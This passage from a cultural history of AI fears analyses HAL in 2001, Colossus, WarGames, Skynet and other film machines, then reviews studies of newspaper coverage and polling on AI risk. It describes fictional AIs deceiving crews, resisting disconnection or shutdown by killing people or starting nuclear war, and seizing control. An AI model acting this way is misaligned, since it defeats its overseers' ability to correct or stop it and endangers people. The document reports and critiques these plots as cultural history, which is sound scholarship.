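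HAL's conversation was further ahead of research than its other abilities. ELIZA, a program that appeared two years before the film, could rephrase a sentence but had no understanding of its subject. In 1997, the year of HAL's fictional birth, specialists assessed the computer in the book *HAL's Legacy*. Kirkus Reviews reported that they all remarked on the extraordinary care Kubrick and Clarke had taken with the science, but they did not expect anyone to build HAL by 2001. Few film-goers in 1968 could have told which of HAL's abilities were real and which were imaginary.

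### Why HAL kills

HAL reports that part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts find nothing wrong with the part, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips. It kills Poole outside the ship, cuts off life support to three hibernating crew members and refuses to let Bowman back in, telling him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise.

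Viewers never learn outright why HAL made the first mistake, but they get a clue. Just before the false report, HAL tells Bowman that it still suspects "there are some extremely odd things about this mission". After Bowman disconnects HAL, a recorded message reveals that only HAL knew the mission's purpose.

Clarke's novel develops this clue into a full explanation. HAL's makers built it to give accurate information, but officials then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two men it worked with. Clarke describes a "conflict between truth, and concealment of truth" (quoted in Dennett and Stork, 2020, *Did HAL Commit Murder?*). The strain caused HAL to make errors, which led the crew to consider switching it off. According to the chapter summary in LitCharts' *2001*, HAL might still have coped if it had not believed that disconnection meant death. Without the crew, HAL would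 no longer have to deceive anyone or risk being disconnected.

Kubrick gave a different reason, telling the critic Joseph Gelmis that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" when shown that it could make mistakes. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* quotes the interview. According to Far Out Magazine's *Stanley Kubrick’s astute prediction regarding the future of AI*, Kubrick also said in it that he wanted people to imagine sharing a planet with machines that were as intelligent as themselves and had "the same emotional potentialities". A script from February 1966, which Abrams thinks Kubrick wrote mostly alone, calls HAL a conscious being "capable of pain and pleasure". Early drafts included the secret orders, but Kubrick later cut the narration and most of the explanatory scenes, which left both explanations possible.

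The two explanations lead to different worries. Clarke's implies that people caused the deaths by giving contradictory orders, and that more careful people could have prevented them. Kubrick's implies that any machine clever enough to have feelings might break down as a person does, whatever its orders. *Artificial intelligence talks (and talks)* (2018), published in The Conversation, offers a third explanation, in which HAL kills because it wrongly believes that the crew could endanger the mission. But that belief had some basis, since the two men were planning to disconnect HAL, the only member of the expedition awake who knew its purpose.

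HAL is hard to classify as malicious or indifferent. It shows no hatred and has no wish to rule anyone, but it plans the deaths rather than causing them as a side effect. In an essay from *HAL's Legacy* that Dennett and Stork reprint, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that the law requires a murderer to have purposes and beliefs, but not feelings. HAL has purposes and beliefs, including beliefs about its own thoughts. Dennett also thinks that HAL may have an excuse, such as insanity. HAL does not carry out a machine takeover, since it seizes one ship and holds it for a few hours.

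### How other films explain the turn

Evil computers had appeared in films before HAL. The Conversation (2024) points to a supercomputer in *The Invisible Boy* (1957) and another, Alpha 60, that rules a city in Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965). But the critic Bob Mondello is mostly fair when he calls HAL, in Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'*, a shock to audiences used to film robots that were "about brawn, not brain" and generally did somebody else's bidding. After HAL, such computers became much more common, and screenwriters had to find reasons for them to turn on people.

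| Film | The machine's task | Cause of the turn | Kind of machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Run a spaceship and keep its mission secret | Conflicting orders (Clarke) or shock at its own mistake (Kubrick), then the threat of disconnection | Between indifferent and malicious |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Prevent war by controlling America's nuclear missiles | It concludes that peace requires ruling people | Too literal |
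| *Westworld* (1973) | Entertain guests at a theme park | A fault that spreads from robot to robot | Unclear |
| *WarGames* (1983) | Simulate nuclear war and control the missiles | A boy starts a game, and the computer tries to win it | Too literal |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) | Run America's defences | It sees everyone as a threat; in the sequel, operators try to switch it off | Malicious, from self-defence |
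| *The Matrix* (1999) | Serve people, before the story begins | A war that either side may have started | Malicious |
| *I, Robot* (2004) | Oversee robots that obey Asimov's Three Laws | It decides that protecting humanity means governing it | Reads its orders too broadly |
| *Her* (2013) | Organise a man's life and keep him company | It outgrows people and leaves | Friendly |
| *Transcendence* (2014) | Preserve a dying scientist's mind | Its growing power frightens people into attacking it | Probably friendly |

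*Colossus* is the only one of these films that shows a takeover from beginning to end. The American government seals a computer inside a mountain, where no one can tamper with it, and gives it control of the country's nuclear weapons. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers fire missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then announces its rule to the world in a speech quoted on TechnoLlama, a law scholar's blog: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained." It promises to end famine and disease, and puts its designer in charge of building even better machines.

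The film's plot resembles Norbert Wiener's example of the monkey's paw. The designers asked the computer for peace without specifying that people should stay free, and they had made it impossible for themselves to change the request. The film came out months before *Life* printed Minsky's supposed warning about switching off such a computer.

*WarGames* is closer still to Wiener, who in 1960 had imagined a machine that learned from war games and sacrificed its country for a victory on points. In the film, the US Air Force finds that more than a fifth of its missile officers will not turn their launch keys in a test, and gives the job to a computer. A teenager, David Lightman, who thinks he has broken into a games company's system, asks the computer to play "Global Thermonuclear War". It keeps playing after he hangs up, and starts searching for the real launch codes. When he asks whether this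 is a game or real, it answers, "What's the difference?" Lightman prevents a war by making it play noughts and crosses against itself. Careful players always draw, so the computer learns that some games have no winner. It then simulates every plan for nuclear war and finds no winner there either. The screenwriters added this last-minute lesson, and Wiener had offered no such reassurance.

Skynet, the defence computer in the *Terminator* films, is the usual example of a malicious machine, but its motive changes between films. In the first, a soldier from the future says that it saw all people as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond". In the sequel, Skynet learns so fast that its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. HAL kills for the same reason, on a smaller scale. A machine can fear for its survival without hating people, but the distinction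 hardly matters to viewers once they see Skynet's robots crushing human skulls.

Michael Crichton, who wrote and directed *Westworld*, gave his robots no motive. Guests at a theme park pay to shoot them, and technicians repair them overnight, until the robots start to shoot back. An engineer compares the spread of faults to an infectious disease. He touches on the third step of Good's argument when he says that other computers designed some of the robots and that nobody knows exactly how they work. When the technicians cut the power, the robots keep running on their batteries, and the technicians suffocate, trapped behind electric doors. Crichton also used a computer to show a robot gunslinger's view of the world as coloured blocks, much like the grid of brightness values in which the real robot Shakey looked for edges.

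In *I, Robot*, the central computer VIKI reasons that people keep starting wars and poisoning the planet, so a machine that must protect them has to take away their freedom. Colossus reaches the same conclusion by following the exact words of its order, whereas VIKI reinterprets a rule about individual human beings to cover all of humanity. Asimov had written about machines that quietly run the world for people's good, but the film adds an army of robots imposing a curfew.

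The later films in the table are gentler. Samantha, the operating system in *Her*, breaks the hero's heart but does nothing worse, and she leaves with the other operating systems for somewhere people can't follow. In *Transcendence*, a scientist's copied mind heals the sick but also connects them to itself. The government helps to destroy it, and the world loses its electricity in the process. The ending suggests that the scientist never meant any harm.

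### WarGames and the White House

President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. At a White House meeting on nuclear missiles a few days later, he described the plot to the generals and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the country's senior military officer, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar.

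Fifteen months after that question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers. It warned that outsiders could get into these systems, and it put the National Security Agency in charge of protecting them. Congress objected to giving a spy agency power over civilian computers, and in 1987 it moved much of the work to the National Bureau of Standards. *WarGames* also influenced Congress. A House committee preparing the first federal computer crime law, which passed in 1984, described as realistic the scenes in which Lightman's computer dials one number after another.

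Reagan had asked about the boy's break-in, and none of these measures concerned a machine that might start a war by itself, as nearly happens in the film. The worry about hackers was older than the film. The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who had warned in 1967 that anyone could break into a computer with outside connections. Ware told them that a military computer might well have an open telephone line, because some officer would want to work from home. His warning had been available to the government for 16 years before the film prompted the president to ask about the problem.

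### Are the famous films typical?

A list of famous films is a poor sample, because people remember the frightening ones. Ascher (1962), a mathematician at Ithaca College, surveyed written stories about computers for the December issue of *Computers and Automation*, a trade magazine founded by Edmund Berkeley, who wrote *Giant Brains*. In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, she found that machines turning on their makers had been an early theme but "no longer seems to be a major theme". She suggested this was because Asimov's laws had made the obedient robot respectable, and because her survey covered only computers, which usually can't move about.

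Most of the stories focused on human responsibility. In Asimov's "The Feeling of Power", people have relied on computers for so long that a man who can multiply on paper astonishes the generals, who want to put cheap human pilots in their missiles. In other stories, a computer follows its orders too literally. The computer in "Dumb Waiter" keeps running an evacuated city and gets in the way of the people trying to return. Ascher did notice a newspaper editorial that raised the fear of machines taking over and reassured its readers that "one can always pull out the plug". Six years later, HAL killed people to avoid being disconnected.

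Ascher did not say how she chose her stories, and she gave no totals. Later surveys are larger but also give no totals. The Conversation (2024) describes a scholar's study of more than 50 films about AI with human-level abilities. The study found that fear of AI stayed "remarkably consistent" while its setting changed, from the Cold War in the 1950s to the space race, then video games in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. Friendlier machines became more common in recent decades. These conclusions describe the films as a group and do not include the share in which a machine rebels.

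Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of Cambridge University surveyed 300 works, some of them non-fiction, in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They sorted them into four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for long life but fear losing their humanity, hope for ease but fear becoming obsolete, hope for gratification but fear that machines will replace human company, and hope for power over others but fear that the machines will rise up. Takeover is only one of the four fears, but it could still be the most common, since the four are kinds of story and may differ in how many works they cover.

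Friendly machines have been on screen for as long as hostile ones. Robby the Robot in *Forbidden Planet* (1956), a film that impressed Kubrick, seizes up when his master orders him to shoot a man. *Star Wars* (1977) made two robots into comic heroes, and the most popular character in *Terminator 2* is a killer robot reprogrammed to protect a boy. Hostile and friendly machines often share a film. Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) is about a lovable rubbish-collecting robot, but its villain is a ship's autopilot with a single red eye like HAL's. The writers expected even the audience of a children's comedy to recognise the disobedient computer. They also used Clarke's explanation for its behaviour, since the autopilot is following an old secret order never to return to Earth.

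### Stories about something else

Many critics think that these plots are only partly about computers. Slavery is their oldest other subject, and the robots' rising in Čapek's *R.U.R.* is easy to read as a slave revolt. Kevin LaGrandeur's 2011 article on the artificial slave starts with Aristotle, who wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. In *Blade Runner* (1982), the manufactured people who escape to Earth were made for slave labour, as their leader says. *The Matrix* leaves open how its war began, but the Wachowskis explained it in *The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of short films. A household robot kills an owner who intends to scrap it, a court rejects its plea of self-defence, and people later attack the country that the surviving machines have founded. Viewers of that version are likely to side with the machines, even though the story is meant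 to spread fear of them.

*Westworld* can be read as a film about labour, since its robots are staff whose job includes being killed by customers every day. Like Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves, this reading gives the machines a motive for revolt, but the motive is taken from people.

Abrams reads HAL as a parent. The computer feeds the astronauts, watches over their health and brushes aside their doubts as an adult might a child's. HAL was originally Athena, with a woman's voice, and Abrams sees in it the fussing, overbearing mother of American Jewish comedy. *Mad* magazine's parody at the time had the same idea, with the dying computer complaining that Bowman never phones. Abrams also finds many allusions to the Holocaust. Some are persuasive, such as the bland message "Life Functions Terminated" that appears when HAL kills the sleeping crew. Others, such as reading a broken wine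 glass as a reference to the Nazi pogrom of 1938, would hardly have occurred to anyone in the cinema. But early reviewers did see more in HAL than a computer. The Christian Science Monitor's critic compared it to Hitler, and Newsweek's thought it behaved like the injured party in a gay couple's quarrel.

The Cold War reading is the easiest to support because the threat of nuclear war is part of the plots. Colossus, the *WarGames* computer and Skynet all control nuclear weapons, and TechnoLlama treats the last two as products of the fear of nuclear annihilation. Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) had already dealt with that fear. In it, a mad American general orders an attack on the Soviet Union, whose Doomsday Machine will automatically destroy all life in response. The Soviets made this mindless machine impossible to switch off so that it would deter an attack, but they did not tell the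 Americans about it in time.

A rough test of how much a plot depends on a computer is whether a person could take its place. A cruel general could do most of what Skynet does, and a resentful butler could do most of what the robots of *Westworld* do. Isabella Hermann, who studies AI in science fiction, argues that such films are dramas for a human audience, so writers give machines human motives whether or not real machines could have them. The computers in *Colossus* and *WarGames* are harder to replace with people. Audiences would find it absurd if a general fought a war without knowing that it was real, or enslaved the world because his orders said only to keep the peace. They could believe it of a computer because engineers and journalists had been telling them since 1946 that computers do exactly what they are instructed to do.

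## How newspapers and magazines covered AI, in counts and in cases

Historians remember the newspaper reports of 1954 and 1958 and the *Life* article of 1970 partly because they are striking, so they may not represent what people usually read. Several researchers have tried to correct for this by analyzing hundreds of articles, and in one case millions. They measured tone and subject matter fairly well but mostly left out headlines and pictures, where film monsters often appear.

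### Who made computers into thinking machines

In 1993 C. Dianne Martin, who also studied the ENIAC headlines, argued that journalists had created the myth of an "awesome thinking machine" while computer scientists tried to correct it. She later supported this with examples from 1946. A group photograph showed the eight men responsible for ENIAC, but newspapers instead printed pictures of the room, in which people looked small and fragile among the switches and lights. Martin compared these pictures to Fritz Lang's 1927 film *Metropolis*. J. Presper Eckert, who invented ENIAC with John Mauchly, played the machine down. He was puzzled only that nobody had built it 10 or 15 years sooner, since the parts had been available.

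The scientists and engineers were less consistent than this suggests. Martin includes Alan Turing among those who resisted the myth, because he told a reporter in November 1946 that decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism". But less than five years later he told BBC listeners to expect machines to take control. Martin also quotes the president of Remington Rand, a computer manufacturer, who in 1961 repeated the exaggerated claim that one top American physicist with one of the newest computers could out-produce 1,000 Russian engineers.

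Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore argue directly against Martin in *Imagining the thinking machine* (2017). They studied *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*, where researchers wrote for a wide readership of scientists and engineers. They took 1,240 articles from the index of *Scientific American* and about 600 from *New Scientist*, covering 1950 to 1975, and closely read about 100 from each.

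Researchers in these magazines often described machines in words normally used for living things. In 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested that the designers of the great computers had copied their own brains without realising it. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny wrote that a normal human being "is like the universal machine". Some headlines went further than the research. In 1971 *New Scientist* ran a report about a robot with a sense of touch under the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling".

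Contributors also treated the machines' failings as temporary. One was confident in 1964 that within twenty years a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of a city. An anonymous writer suggested in 1960 that AI might help to cure cancer, which could be defined as an error in a control system. Both magazines printed sceptics too. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a machine with enough vacuum tubes to match the brain's complexity would need a skyscraper to house it, the power of Niagara Falls to run it and the falls' entire flow to cool it.

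Natale and Ballatore think the sceptics helped the idea of a thinking machine persist, much as arguments with debunkers keep parapsychology in public view. That is plausible, but to show this they would need to compare AI with a technology that had few critics. They chose these magazines because they covered the subject often, and dropped *Popular Mechanics* because it covered it too little. Their 200 articles therefore show how researchers wrote about thinking machines, but not how common such writing was.

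Even so, the articles are good evidence against blaming journalists alone, since researchers made many of the comparisons under their own names. Martin is still right that some scientists objected in 1946 and that headline writers took little notice. None of the three patterns Natale and Ballatore describe involves machines seizing power. The researchers promised a machine that could think, and readers who feared it would rule people must have got that idea elsewhere.

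### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz made the largest count in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They collected everything the New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million articles. They worked with paragraphs because people labelling a whole article tend to miss things, while a single sentence may make no sense alone. A program selected the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left just over 8,000.

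They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 15 cents for each paragraph they labelled. Three people rated each paragraph from one to five on how closely it concerned AI and on how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked boxes for hopes, such as better healthcare, and concerns, such as job losses, military uses and loss of control.

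Fast and Horvitz kept the paragraphs with an average relevance above 3 and grouped them by article. They counted an article as optimistic if its average attitude rating was above 3 and pessimistic if it was below 3. The raters agreed 97 percent of the time on whether a paragraph was about AI, but only 70 percent of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The share of the paper's articles that mentioned AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period.

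These results are compatible. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 articles about AI in one year, of which 12 are optimistic, 5 are pessimistic and 1 mentions loss of control. Years later it runs 200, of which 120 are optimistic, 50 are pessimistic and 30 mention loss of control. The overall tone has not changed, but the share of articles that mention loss of control has tripled from 5 to 15 percent, and a regular reader will come across the idea 30 times in a year instead of once.

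Raters found concern about loss of control in only 231 paragraphs over thirty years, or fewer than eight a year, and that figure is probably too high. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if at least one of the three raters had marked it. When they checked this rule for concern about military uses of AI, about 80 percent of the paragraphs it picked out did express the concern. Requiring two votes removed all the mistakes but also lost 41 percent of the genuine cases. If the raters were equally accurate about loss of control, about 44 of the 231 paragraphs would be mistakes. But Fast and Horvitz used the same rule for every year, so it is unlikely to have created the rise.

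A more awkward problem is that Fast and Horvitz used films to define the loss-of-control category. Their examples were "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios", the second named after a 2015 film about a robot that escapes its maker. A rater with those films in mind might well have put a joke about Skynet in that category.

Their results also suggest that fiction kept AI in the newspaper during the slump that began in the late 1980s, when laboratories provided little news. For each five-year period, they identified which of the newspaper's own subject keywords appeared unusually often with AI. "Space weapons" stood out in the late 1980s, "chess" in the late 1990s and "doomsday" between 2010 and 2015. The connection with science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s, as the newspaper's coverage of AI declined, although fiction would also have looked more prominent simply because there were fewer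 other articles. But worry about losing control became much more common only in recent years, when research was making news again.

### What one newspaper can stand for

Fast and Horvitz treat the Times as a proxy for public opinion. To test this, they trained a program on their labelled paragraphs to recognise loss of control, then ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on Reddit, a large discussion site. They found a similar trend. But Reddit's users were not typical of the public, and they often discussed articles from newspapers like the Times, so the similarity may show only that they were discussing what they had just read.

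In 1958, the Times also reported on the perceptron more calmly than papers in Boston and Tulsa, which invoked Frankenstein. If that difference lasted, a count based on the Times will underestimate how much alarming coverage the public saw.

Searching for particular words is also unreliable, especially in older articles. Fast and Horvitz had no full texts from before 1986, so they searched short summaries going back to 1956. They found 40 that mentioned AI, the earliest from 1977, and 247 that mentioned robots. The robots in the 1950s summaries were mostly guided missiles. The first article they found expressing fear that AI would destroy jobs dated from the early 1980s, but in 1964 Burck had already described columnists' fear of mass unemployment. Those columnists wrote about computers and automation, so a search for "AI" and "robot" would usually have missed them. It would probably also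 have missed coverage of the navy's self-teaching "electronic brain".

### Other counts of the same decades

Many AI researchers have complained that the press frightened the public with pictures from *The Terminator*. In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) called this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" and tested it on news from 1956 to 2018. They used Google software that scores whether a text's tone is positive or negative, and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative. According to *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), which summarises earlier research, Garvey and Maskal's sources included the Times, the Associated Press, Reuters and CNBC, and most of the coverage was positive.

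This broadens the evidence beyond one paper, but the software measures something slightly different from fear. Fast and Horvitz used human raters because ordinary sentiment analysis does not distinguish optimism from pessimism. A report admiring a machine that outwits its makers could score as positive and still worry readers.

For *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) searched the New York Times and the Washington Post for articles on AI and automation from 1985 to 2020. Removing duplicates and very short items left 10,089 articles, and they read about one in ten. They sorted these 1,039 articles into ten frames, from "gate to heaven", in which technology solves everything, to "Frankenstein's monster", in which it threatens humanity. The most common were "helping hand", "shortcoming" and "conflict". The coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic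 overall, but more dystopian until the end of the 1990s and more utopian after that.

The early gloom does not mean that reporters in the 1980s feared a machine takeover, because some of it was about what AI could not do. Cools and colleagues counted "shortcoming" as a dystopian frame, and one of their examples is a 1989 complaint in the Washington Post that translating machines could manage words but "not meaning". Fast and Horvitz also found that complaints about slow progress peaked in 1988.

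"Frankenstein's monster" is also an unreliable sign of takeover fear. Cools and colleagues illustrate the frame with a machine that takes over jobs, and they found it especially often in articles about work. They named a milder frame the "Kasparov syndrome", after the chess champion who lost to a computer. In this frame, machines threaten to outclass people, but people keep their autonomy. Their example is job losses in a parcel department. In 1984, Waldrop had used "Frankenstein Anxiety" for the fear of unemployment, and the Frankenstein name still covered fears of both unemployment and takeover when researchers began to count them.

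Coverage of technology in general seems to have moved the other way. In *Why So Sad?* (2017), published by the American think tank ITIF, Allen studied US print media from 1986 to 2013. He found largely favourable reports in the 1980s and early 1990s, many of them about economic and military advantages, and then growing attention to harmful effects such as displacement. If this is right, the optimism about AI after 2000 did not just reflect a general enthusiasm for technology. But ITIF promotes innovation and had some incentive to find the press too gloomy.

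None of these researchers found that fear of AI dominated the news before 2015. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* suggests that computer scientists' complaints about "killer robots" may still be sincere. Some articles were illustrated with a robot from the *Terminator* films, and a researcher is likely to remember that picture above a report on her own work better than a dozen dull articles about search engines.

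### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Kasparov had won their first match the year before. Deep Blue scored about 200 million positions a second, using a much more elaborate version of the method in Arthur Samuel's checkers program.

Deep Blue chose moves by assuming that its opponent would always find the best reply. Suppose one move allows replies that leave the computer with a score of either +3 or −5, and another allows replies that leave it with +1 or 0. The first move could lead to the highest score, but a good opponent will choose the reply that leads to −5. The worst result of the second move is 0, so the computer plays that one. All Deep Blue could do was repeat this reasoning many moves ahead.

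Before the match, *Newsweek* put Kasparov on its cover with the words "The Brain's Last Stand". *The New York Times*, in a passage that Fast and Horvitz quote, reported that pundits were already calling the match a milestone in the "inexorable advance of artificial intelligence". After his defeat, Kasparov told reporters that he was afraid when he saw something well beyond his understanding. He also suspected that a human player had helped the machine. In the conservative *Weekly Standard*, the columnist Charles Krauthammer titled his essay on the match "Be Afraid".

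Most of this was the old fear of inferiority, sharper now because chess stood for intelligence and the loser was the best player in the world. Krauthammer went further and worried about what such machines might become. On its website, IBM answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used AI, in keeping with its old caution about the term.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, explained its limits by comparing it with HAL, the computer in *2001*. In *HAL's Legacy*, he analysed the film's chess game and noticed that HAL seems to set a trap for a weaker player, which a program built to assume the best reply would not do. HAL was playing against Frank Poole in particular, whereas Deep Blue searched for the best move against any opponent.

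### The panel of 2009

In February 2009 a panel of AI researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss where their field might lead. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had set up the panel and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. According to the interim report that August, the panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control. It took nearer problems more seriously, including crime, privacy and who is responsible when a machine makes a decision. It also recommended more research on keeping complex systems predictable.

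The New York Times had already reported the meeting on its front page in July, under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". John Markoff's article began with scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" and were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. Further down, he wrote that the researchers agreed they were a long way from HAL. He used the film to reassure readers, but they would already have seen the headline, and mentioning HAL also reminded them of the danger he was playing down.

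Fast and Horvitz quote the opening of Markoff's article as an example of growing concern about losing control. Horvitz had led the panel, and he and Fast based some of their categories on its work. The article counts as an expression of the fear under their rules, although most of the scientists in it doubted the danger was real. Fast and Horvitz also mention this front-page story and progress in neural networks when discussing the steep rise in coverage from late 2009, but say the cause is unclear.

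### The "Terminator centre"

In November 2012 newspapers reported that Cambridge University was planning a centre to study threats to human survival. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype. They meant to study dangers from biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war as well as AI. The BBC's headline was "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied", and the Daily Mail called the project a "Terminator centre".

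Price had told the Associated Press that the danger came from "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". He was describing indifferent machines, but the headlines were about an uprising and a killer robot. A reader who rejected the Terminator story as silly might easily have thought he had also rejected Price's argument.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that this had become a habit. News articles carried Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face, and critics then attacked film plots as though researchers had proposed them. Nearly all the serious writers he had studied rejected the idea of a robot uprising and worried instead that machines would be indifferent to humans. Eden was openly defending the debate about AI risk, but the Cambridge headlines support his complaint. They also brought a small academic project much more attention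 than accurate headlines would have.

### Hawking at the cinema

When *Transcendence* opened in April 2014, Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used the film to get attention for their own argument in an article published online that month. The British newspaper The Independent published a version on 1 May, titled *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. The scientists began with the film's stars, Johnny Depp and Morgan Freeman, and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

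They then turned from the film to recent research, including self-driving cars and the computer that won *Jeopardy!* They argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. They also cited I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which Depp's character calls "transcendence", and said that such a transition "might play out differently from in the movie". They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all.

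Their best-known comparison also sounds like a film. If an alien civilisation sent a message that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would not just reply that they would leave the lights on. The comparison makes a good case for preparing early, but it assumes that superhuman machines will arrive. Researchers disagreed about whether and when that would happen, and the article gives no estimate beyond "the coming decades".

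The headline left out Hawking's three co-authors and attributed to him a remark about *Transcendence* that does not appear in the article, so a reader could think he had reviewed the film. Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, a trade-press report, also explained the warning through *Transcendence*. The reporter had not seen the film, and borrowed a critic's comparison with the "predatory mainframes and cyborgs" of *2001* and other films. An American blogger had already quoted the April version under his own title, *We should take Skynet seriously*, though the Independent's text never mentions Skynet.

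Tegmark had done much of the organising and had "rallied" Hawking and the others, according to The Humanist's *Cosmic Quest*. The Independent article complains that little serious research on the risks was going on outside four non-profit institutes. The first it names is the Cambridge centre, whose advisory board included Hawking, Tegmark and Russell, as University of Cambridge (2014) announced a few days later. The Independent's notes about the authors do not mention this. Readers would have wanted to know that the scientists were recommending work they were involved in, though this does not weaken their argument.

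### Demons and killer robots

For *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, Jones (2015) gathered 340 articles published in 2014 by the New York Times, the Guardian, the Sydney Morning Herald and the Toronto Star. He had difficulty finding one that didn't refer to a film in its text or pictures, and none used a fictional AI as a good example. One expert in the Sydney Morning Herald said he wanted to build something like HAL, "except that it wouldn't kill people".

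Jones doesn't count the references to science fiction, and he concentrated on 105 articles that argued at length about what AI might do. Such articles are more likely to mention science fiction than reports about a new phone are. His choice of articles probably also explains why he found the coverage mostly negative, while Fast and Horvitz, who included every passing mention of AI, found the New York Times mostly optimistic in the same period. The headlines he cites include "Beware killer robots" and "Our machine masters", but the first was about autonomous weapons, which are dangerous even if they obey their owners perfectly.

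Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, attracted even more attention that year. In June he told the television channel CNBC that AI could have frightening results, and mentioned *The Terminator*. In August he recommended Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At a public event at MIT in October, he said that by developing AI "we are summoning the demon". He compared this to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon.

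Musk's image of a demon predates film and resembles the malicious genie that Norbert Wiener cited in 1960. It conveys overconfidence well, but it also suggests a malicious machine, because a demon already wants to do harm. The Sydney Morning Herald quoted the remark in December under a headline about whether this was the way the world ends.

Hawking returned to the subject that month when the BBC asked him in an interview about the new software that helped him communicate. His warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" spread worldwide. Edge's *Will artificial intelligence spell the end of humanity?* (2016) also includes the less famous part of his view, that the simple AI of the time was useful but he feared machines that could improve themselves independently.

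Some writers no longer needed to explain how such machines would cause harm. A blog post published by New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) that November describes step by step how machines might build cleverer machines. For readers who expected this to end badly, it says, "you know the story. Skynet. The Matrix. Robot overlords." The post uses these names instead of explaining why machines cleverer than people would come to rule them, and the films they refer to give different reasons.

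### The open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded, published an open letter on AI after a conference in Puerto Rico. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did Russell, Horvitz and many other AI researchers. They wrote that AI could bring great benefits and that it was worth studying how to avoid the pitfalls. They wanted research to make AI systems reliable as well as more capable, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

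The letter does not mention demons, films or threats to the human race. A longer accompanying document did discuss losing control of very intelligent machines, alongside unemployment, the law and software security. The technology site CNET nevertheless ran the headline "Artificial intelligence experts sign open letter to protect mankind from machines". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, later observed that both sides of the debate had appeared "in caricature", with some headlines suggesting doom and others a reprieve from it. The signatories had tried to avoid headlines about doom, but they included Hawking and Musk, whose statements about AI were already known to many readers.

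## What the public told pollsters, and whether films changed attitudes

In 1963, five years before *2001: A Space Odyssey* reached cinemas, interviewers asked about 3,000 American adults what they thought of computers. Robert S. Lee, who published the results in *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* (1970), found two main beliefs behind the answers. One was that the computer was a useful tool that served human purposes. The other was that it was a thinking machine that acted more or less on its own, which filled the people who believed it with awe and made them feel inferior.

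### What Lee meant by independent beliefs

Lee used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements that people tend to accept or reject together. Each group, or factor, is a sign of an underlying belief. The two beliefs he found were independent, so people who held one were no more or less likely to hold the other.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 people think computers are useful, and 40 of the same 100 people think they are awesome thinking machines. If the beliefs are independent, about 24 of the 60 who find computers useful will be in awe of them, as will about 16 of the 40 who don't. That is 40 percent of each group, so a pollster couldn't use a person's view of whether computers are useful to predict whether that person is in awe of them.

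This helps to explain how newspaper readers could welcome IBM's translator or the navy's perceptron and still find such machines unsettling. It also suggests that the computer industry's campaign against the "giant brain" image was harder than the industry may have realised, because companies could persuade customers that computers were useful without making them any less awed by the machines.

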